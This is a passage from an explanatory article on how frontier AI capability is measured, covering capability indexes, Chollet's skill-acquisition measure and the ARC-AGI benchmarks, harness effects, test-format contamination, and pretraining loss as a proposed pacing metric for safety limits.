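The size of the ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses one as a threshold. Cotra explains that one of its thresholds is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. She thinks the company has already crossed it. The policy therefore needs a scale that can distinguish progress that is 1.5 times as fast from progress that is 2.8 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic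 risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Whether a scale that predicts is good enough

Epoch AI treats its index, the ECI, as roughly linear in capability. According to Lewis, its published guidance is that a change in the trend shows a real change in the pace of progress, though other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. The main support for this reading is that different measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. The ECI, an index of maths benchmarks and the logarithm of METR's time horizon all showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. The fourth, a benchmark called WeirdML, did not.

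Agreement among three measures is decent evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how much. Epoch AI estimates that the pace increased by 90% on the ECI, starting in April, but by only 40% on METR's time horizon, starting in October. Lewis adds that the three measures may share a distortion, since all of them combine older, easier tests with newer ones that separate models more sharply. WeirdML, the one measure that shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark and doesn't combine tests in this way.

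A more practical defence is that a scale can be useful without being the true one. If ten extra points on an index reliably went with the same saving in working hours, an employer could read points as hours saved and decide what an upgrade is worth without settling what capability really is.

The available outcomes do not track the scales closely. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. Lewis compares growth in time horizons with the results of METR's studies of working programmers. While horizons grew about fivefold, the measured effect of AI on the programmers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to a tentative gain of about 20%.

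Revenue at least has units that everyone accepts. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. The combined rate therefore rises as Anthropic's share of the total grows, even if neither company speeds up. For example, if one company starts at 10 and triples each year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 times in the second and 6.7 times in the third.

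Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, so it cannot be used as a measure of capability. Data on outcomes arrive late. By the time employers know how many hours a model has saved them, it is no longer one of the strongest. To estimate how much better the newest model is, they have to assume that the relationship between test scores and outcomes in older models still holds.

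## Measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Pooled indexes and time horizons both measure what a model can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that this is the wrong quantity for comparing intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet, then at Google, later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. The proposal is attractive for ranking the strongest models because two systems that score 99% on a test may have needed very different amounts of help to do so.

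### Why skill is not enough

Chollet's argument has four steps:

1. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either with *priors* (knowledge built into the system) or with *experience* (training data).
2. Final skill therefore doesn't show how well a system generalises, which means how well it copes with situations that neither its developer nor its data prepared it for.
3. Intelligence is the ability to generalise in this way across a range of tasks.
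4. To compare the intelligence of two systems, an evaluator must set the skill of each against the priors and experience it used.

Playing chess well is stronger evidence of general learning ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program, however, may contain nothing that would help with any other task. In Chollet's view, much of the intelligence behind such a program belongs to the people who wrote it.

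Chollet's claim that developers can raise a system's skill with more training data or built-in knowledge is hard to deny, but his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills is easier to reject. He cites a survey by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system could meet that description by learning quickly or by already having an enormous stock of skills. Anyone who thinks the stock itself counts as intelligence can accept Chollet's claim about skill and still see no reason to measure skill relative to the data and knowledge used to produce it.

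### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

The tasks in the average make up the *scope*, and a claim about a system's intelligence holds only for that scope. For each task, θ is the skill level the system must reach, and w is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. A *curriculum* is the series of examples, practice and feedback from which the system learns. The sum covers every curriculum that would bring the system to the required skill and weights each by its probability, p, so a system gets little credit for learning fast from an unusually helpful but unlikely curriculum.

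The other three quantities are shares of the information in a solution to the task. P, for priors, is the share the system has before it starts. E, for experience, is the share the curriculum supplies. GD is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share still missing after an evaluator accounts for the system's starting knowledge and the best solution to the training examples alone. If a driving test follows the same route as the lessons, a learner who memorised the route will pass, and the generalisation difficulty is close to zero. It is much higher if the test takes place in a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

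Suppose three systems learn a new game and all reach a 90% win rate. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. X starts with 200 of those bits and gets another 100 from practice. Y also starts with 200 but needs 600 from practice. Z starts with 700, because its developer built in most of the strategy, and gets 100 from practice. For simplicity, assume that each system has only one curriculum, that w is 1, and that the generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that priors and experience don't supply.

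| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

X, Y and Z would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but X scores more than nine times as high as Y or Z on Chollet's measure of intelligence. Y and Z score the same because the formula gives equal weight to each bit of built-in knowledge and each bit of training data.

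Experience here means information, not hours of practice. A repeated example adds nothing if the system learned everything in it the first time, but counts again if it didn't. The measure also has no upper limit, and so would never saturate, because the sum of priors and experience can be as small as the system can manage.

### Why nobody can calculate it

The shares in the formula depend on *algorithmic complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A program that prints a million zeros can be very short, but one that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have to be about as long as the list of results.

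To be sure that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to run every shorter one and check that it doesn't produce the same output. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones will eventually stop. Finding a fairly short program therefore sets an upper limit on the complexity, but there is no general way to show that nothing shorter exists.

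Upper limits on these quantities don't help much, because the formula divides one by others, so an overestimate could raise or lower the result. Applying the formula to a language model would be harder still, because an evaluator would need to know how much of the solution to a new task is already present, in some form, in the model's hundreds of billions of parameters. The evaluator would also have to list the tasks, weight each one and assign a probability to every possible course of training.

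### Puzzles that limit what a system can bring

Chollet designed a test that tries to make priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, rather than estimating them. The test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), appeared with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 rows and columns and 10 colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape and recolour it red. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct.

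The rules rely only on *Core Knowledge*, psychologists' term for basic notions that people have from very early in life, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. This is meant to equalise priors. The handful of examples limits experience, and each puzzle has its own rule, which is meant to keep the generalisation difficulty high. If the design works, differences in scores should mostly reflect how efficiently the test-takers learn.

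People found the first version easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. Programs did much worse. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% with a *brute-force search*, which tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that making language models larger helped little as long as they answered without reasoning first. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before it answers.

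Reasoning models then solved most of the rest. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% at roughly $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher at about $12 per puzzle. Most of this 390-fold cost reduction came from running fewer attempts in parallel. Neither figure includes the cost of training, which gives the model most of its priors.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Between two and ten untrained people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The Foundation describes the puzzles as 100% solvable by humans on this basis, but a typical person could score well below 100%.

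The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams scored above the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The large commercial models had already passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

### Games without instructions

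ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then carry out a plan. Early levels teach the basics and later ones combine them. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions are no advantage.

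The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, including those spent on exploring. For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. If people typically need 20 actions and the system takes 40, it has half the human efficiency and scores 25% on that level. Levels it doesn't complete score zero.

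To set the baseline, the Foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and sets h to the upper median, for example the third-best of five. This excludes people who got stuck, so h describes a typical successful player rather than everyone who tried.

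The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system finishes the first three levels of a five-level game, matching human efficiency on levels 1 and 3 but reaching only half of it on level 2. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 100%, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average score across all the games.

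Squaring penalizes wasted moves more heavily and can change which model wins. Suppose two levels have equal weight, and model A has 100% of human efficiency on one and 20% on the other, while model B has 65% on both. Averaging the efficiencies puts B ahead by 65% to 60%, but averaging their squares puts A ahead by 52% to 42%. The Foundation squared the ratio to separate near-human players clearly from inefficient ones. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the distances between scores partly a design decision.

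The scoring rule changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier version that compared systems with the second-best of the ten people and gave no extra credit for beating that person. Under that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. In the Foundation's April paper, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini scored 0.40%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the new baseline was more lenient, so something besides the rule must have changed.

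Scores on the Foundation's standard harness then rose faster than on either of the earlier versions.

| Model | Result reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

The same models did much better when they could keep more of their earlier work. The standard harness carries over only the notes a model writes for itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. OpenAI's own harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material when space ran short. With those settings the model scored 38.3%, which would have put it ahead of Opus 5. But a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, while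 OpenAI's title describes a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them along with the cost. The Foundation now publishes a second score using a "Provider Adapter", which preserves a model's reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

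Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made the advance look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Keeping the reasoning also mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none.

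### Whether the scores separate the best models

The best models are tied on ARC-AGI-1. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table since June 2026 score exactly 98.5%, which suggests that they fail on the same one or two puzzles and that few models will ever score higher. The best models are nearly tied on ARC-AGI-2 too, where the top six entries score between 93.3% and 95.8%. GPT-6.2 is 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but these scores are based on 120 puzzles, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

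ARC-AGI-3 gives two different orders.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, these models score almost the same. The set has 55 games, so each game is worth 1.8 points, and the gap between Fable 5.2 and Argon is about a seventh of a game. Scores differ much more with the standard harness, but even there Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over Astra is worth only six games. If games were scored only as won or lost, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, and the lead would not pass the usual significance test. Partial credit and a game-by-game comparison should both reduce that error, so the lead may well be real, but the standard harness handicaps some models more than others.

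The reversal leaves it unclear what the test is meant to rank. The standard scores measure how well a model plays when it must write down anything it needs to remember. Most customers will use the developer's own settings, and the adapter scores are the better guide to performance under those settings. On the adapter scores, there is very little left to learn from the benchmark about these three models.

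A score based on human efficiency also stops rising soon after a system surpasses human performance. A system that matches the human baseline on every level scores 100%, the same as one that needs half as many actions. The cap prevents a lucky shortcut from dominating the average. In the Foundation's example, people need 20 actions and an AI system finds an exploit that takes 2, which would count as ten times human efficiency without a cap.

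Extra efficiency on one level can make up for poor play on another level of the same game, but the Foundation's paper gives two different limits on how much. Its text caps a level's score at 115%, while its printed formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. In a five-level game, a system that reached the cap on the first four levels could still get full marks if it took up to 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and hardest level under the first limit, or up to 68% more under the second.

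Publishing uncapped action counts would distinguish between some superhuman players, at least for a while. But every level has a shortest solution, and a player who doesn't know the rules has to use some moves to learn them. Once the best systems are close to that minimum, the differences between their counts will mostly depend on which key each happened to try first.

Scores also rose so quickly that the benchmark separated the leading models well for only a few months. At launch, when developers had had the least time to train models on the format, scores were too low to rank anyone. The April leader scored 0.50%, or about a quarter of one game out of 55. By September, one model had reached 99.9% with the adapter. By the time the benchmark could separate the leading models, developers had had about a year to study the format, because the Foundation had previewed an early version in summer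 2025, as The Decoder reports.

### What training before the test hides

The ARC tests measure how much skill a system shows after a few examples or moves, but they do not divide that by the system's prior knowledge, which is the part of Chollet's formula that matters most for current models. The design depends on the assumption that no knowledge beyond Core Knowledge would help. That is plausible for people at a test centre, but not for a model trained on much of the internet and on very large numbers of reasoning problems.

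The Foundation has found signs that this training included its own puzzles. It gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model still matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning. The Foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model. It also describes how a developer could prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing any of them, by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. It believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, perhaps unintentionally.

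A system trained that way would be like Z in the example. Its priors would be large, and the puzzles, though new, would require little generalisation from it, but its score would look the same as X's. The 2025 competition winner, which reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2, also relied on synthetic puzzles, and such entries used hundreds of thousands of them.

Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Commercial models thousands of times larger score above 90%. By Chollet's definition, the small model could be more intelligent than the larger ones, because it may have used far less information to reach its score. Nobody can tell whether it is, because nobody can measure the priors of any of these models. An ARC score can therefore show that a system solves unfamiliar puzzles well, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean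 higher skill-acquisition efficiency.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the tests may measure a narrow aptitude for coloured grids. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on the games, so the low score didn't mean that the model was weak at reasoning in general. Different versions of the test also rank models differently. In ARC Prize's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 (89.2% to 83.9%) but much lower on ARC-AGI-3 (35.0% to 72.4%). Different harnesses might explain some of this, but two good measures of one general learning ability should not produce such different results.

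The Foundation replies that its tests have picked up changes of wider importance. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low for years as models grew larger, then rose sharply when reasoning models arrived, and those models went on to be very useful for programming. The Foundation never claimed that passing would prove general intelligence. In its account of Astra's result, it says the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. This is a fair defence of the tests as a way of spotting something models can't yet do, but it also implies that a high score is weak evidence of how a model would cope with a new task that isn't a small, self-contained game.

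Others may object that users care about a model's skill, not how the model acquired it. A company that needs its accounts checked has no reason to prefer a model that learned accounting from ten examples over one that learned it from ten million. Chollet partly agrees. He calls skill a perfectly appropriate measure when the task, as specified, is the system's whole purpose. He thinks it fails when the system has to handle situations its creator did not plan for, or when someone wants to use it for something else. How much learning efficiency matters depends on how often users' tasks differ from anything in the training data. A buyer comparing the leading models for routine work can reasonably ignore it, but it may be the best available guide for a scientist working on something nobody has tried, provided that an evaluator can measure it.

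A third complaint is that the score counts only moves that affect the game, not the reasoning before them. A system that privately tried out millions of sequences and then played the best would get the same score as one that found the answer immediately. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this choice by arguing that people and machines both make moves, and that real-world moves carry risks that thinking does not. A player still has to learn the rules from the game itself before any private search can help, so low action counts are evidence of learning from little data.

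The Foundation also publishes the cost of each run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost on the grounds that intelligence should include solving problems with minimal resources. On the standard harness, Astra cost less to run when it reasoned more, because it finished the games in fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort.

The model used far more resources than people do, though. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent. The gap is a factor of about 500,000, although the comparison isn't fair because the price of running a model also covers hardware, staff and profit. Astra would still be far less efficient than people on a measure that counted energy. Chollet's formula doesn't settle which resource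 to count, since it includes information but not computation.

The objection with the most direct evidence is that developers can train models for the format. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the full release of ARC-AGI-3, and the model scored nearly four times the previous record on that benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says the pattern is consistent with training on this genre of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic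 used.

ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. For example, the model translated games into algebra, which no earlier model had done in ARC Prize's tests. Better reasoning and training on puzzle games may both explain the lead, since such training could improve reasoning about puzzle games without improving much else.

As a precaution, the Foundation has made only 25 of the 135 games public. The 110 private games are harder and use mechanics that the public ones mostly lack. The official leaderboard also excludes harnesses written for the benchmark, and results from one harness support this exclusion. Researchers built it after studying some of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

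These measures prevent a model from memorising the private games and stop outsiders from supplying the strategy. But a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same style and train on those, and nobody outside the company would know how much this had raised the model's score. The only reliable protection is a format that nobody has seen, so the Foundation has to keep making new ones. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas and not just applying known ones. Its first results should be the least affected by training for the test, but they will help to rank the leading models only if those models can solve more than a tiny fraction of the tasks.

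## Measuring how well a model predicts text

The ARC tests need new formats because developers learn to train for the old ones. Another proposal relies on predicting the next token of a text, a task that has stayed the same since the first language models. Developers have long measured how well their models do this but rarely published the results for their best ones. In November 2026, OpenAI released its figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

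### From probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To test it, an evaluator takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers also call this number the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Lower is better, and a loss of 0 would mean that the model was certain of every token and always right.

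Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on" and the text continues "the kitchen floor", with one token for each word.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) | Bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 80% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| kitchen | 10% | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| floor | 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Average | | 1.07 | 1.55 |

The log-perplexity, or average loss, is 1.07. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average, as Lambert explains in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, and here it is 2.9. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "kitchen" a probability of 1% instead of 10%, its average loss would have been 1.84.

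The last column of the table shows why Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a language model as a compressor. Two people who have the same model can exchange a text in a code that uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability. The shortest possible code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so the three tokens in the example take about 4.6 bits. Without any predictions, encoding three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 would take 53 bits. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses a text into a smaller file, not counting the size of the model itself.

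Word associations alone aren't enough to predict some tokens well. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked calculation better than one that can't, and a model that can work out what a program does will better predict the programmer's next line.

### The case for a shared measure

In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki divides AI development into two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then use prompts, further training on examples and reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that the pretrained model, or *base model*, already has in some form. He believes surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, where loss measures progress.

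Pachocki also argues that loss has stayed useful for longer than the benchmarks. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and running GPT-2 on most of today's tests would be pointless. OpenAI has kept tracking loss, and new abilities have appeared as it fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. He gives approximate figures for later models.

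| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What it could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce major results in mathematics |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Pachocki proposed the measure as part of a plan for developers to agree not to pass certain limits until they could monitor their models better.

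Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, also prefers loss to the amount of computation used in training, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a count of operations leaves out.

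The link between loss and particular abilities is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz points out that almost everything about AI models improves over time, so a falling loss will accompany new abilities whether or not it causes them. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The 0.76 figure comes only from OpenAI's model, and until other companies reach the same loss, nobody can tell whether it marks a threshold for mathematics or just the state of OpenAI's technology at the time.

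Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Ability still grew over that period, with METR's estimated time horizon for OpenAI's models increasing about a hundredfold.

### Four models in two different orders

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, based his reply on this kind of mismatch. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, which developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

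He compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss, and the other three models are almost level. AECI ranks o3 first, o1 second, GPT-4.5 third and GPT-4o last. Loss and AECI clearly give the same order for only one of the six pairs of models, with GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-4o. They give opposite orders for two pairs, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o1 and o3 but ranks below both on AECI. In the other three pairs, the losses differ by 0.002 or less.

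Differences in loss also track differences in AECI poorly. From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Anthropic's models before October 2025 gained about 15 points a year, so 22 points is about a year and a half of progress at that pace. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Reinforcement learning explains most of this. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before that training begins. The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 suggest that their base models were the same or very similar. OpenAI then trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which gave them much higher scores without changing the base model's loss. Some of the gain also comes from the extra computation o1 and o3 use on each answer.

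Measuring the loss of the finished model would not solve the problem. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right result, which may not make it better at predicting other people's text. The model must also predict each token immediately, without reasoning first. Pachocki concedes this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability but does not lower perplexity.

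*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A developer that reaches GPT-4o's loss can probably build something at least as capable as GPT-4o, but the loss does not show whether the finished model will be closer to GPT-4o or to o3.

### Whether loss ranks the base models correctly

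Pachocki's argument is consistent with this comparison if loss is meant to measure a model's potential. On that view, GPT-4.5 had the strongest base of the four models, and OpenAI had done less to bring out its abilities. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the only models in the table without o1's kind of reasoning training, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher on AECI. A single pair supports the argument only slightly. A proper test would give several base models the same reinforcement learning and check whether the one with the lowest loss scored highest.

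AECI is also an imperfect standard, because it concentrates on checkable tasks, which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. It may therefore exaggerate o3's lead over GPT-4.5 in work that is harder to mark, such as writing. But o3 leads by 12 points, and loss would rank the two models correctly only if it were a better guide to general capability than hundreds of benchmarks.

Progress also sped up at different times on the two measures. Epoch AI's index began rising faster around April 2024, but OpenAI's loss barely moved then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures and estimated that the slope changed in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from GPT-4's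 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

A sudden change in loss does not by itself show what caused it. Replying to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Loss would then fall steeply without any lasting change in the pace of research. OpenAI likewise attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation.

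### Different tokens and different texts

Even for base models, a comparison of log-perplexity between companies is fair only if their *tokenisers* (the software that cuts text into tokens) divide the text in the same way. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the number of tokens.

Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The first model's tokeniser splits the file into 1,000 tokens, and the second's splits it into 1,100. Their log-perplexities are therefore 1.00 and 0.91, a larger gap than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although both models would compress the file to the same size. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens removes the difference and gives both models about 0.36 *bits per byte*.

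The problem may affect OpenAI's own trend, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokeniser cuts code into fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss per token would look too high, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would be an artefact. The change should not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, because it came before all four.

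Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This direct comparison was possible because the two companies use the same tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the text. Suleyman called this a special case, and he expects that other companies will need to report bits per byte and agree on different test texts.

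Bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do better on OpenAI's code than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Pachocki notes that code would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A company's own code may also favour its own models, because the training data can include other files by the same programmers. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

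A long test text would at least keep chance error small, since every token adds evidence. If losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the text had 100,000 independent tokens, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.007. GPT-4.5's lead of 0.026 over o3 would then be nearly four standard errors, while o3's lead of 0.002 over o1 could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models token by token would reduce the error, but correlation between tokens in the same file increases it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the measurement may have produced the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

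An average over every token also gives little weight to the tokens that matter most. Much of any program consists of brackets, repeated names and other tokens that a weak model can predict. If one token in a thousand depends on solving a hard problem, and a new model raises the probability of each such token from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.002. If the new model also became slightly worse at predicting punctuation, its score could be the same as the old model's, though most users would much prefer the new one.

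A model can predict a text well without being right. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. If a text repeats a popular mistake, the model that assigns the mistake a higher probability gets the lower loss. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

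### The unknown floor

Loss also has a limit, because no model could predict a text perfectly. A programmer may choose between two equally good names for a variable, and even a reader who fully understands the program can't know which one comes next. The best possible prediction gives each name 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that token. The average unavoidable loss is the *entropy* of the text, and no model can have a lower expected loss.

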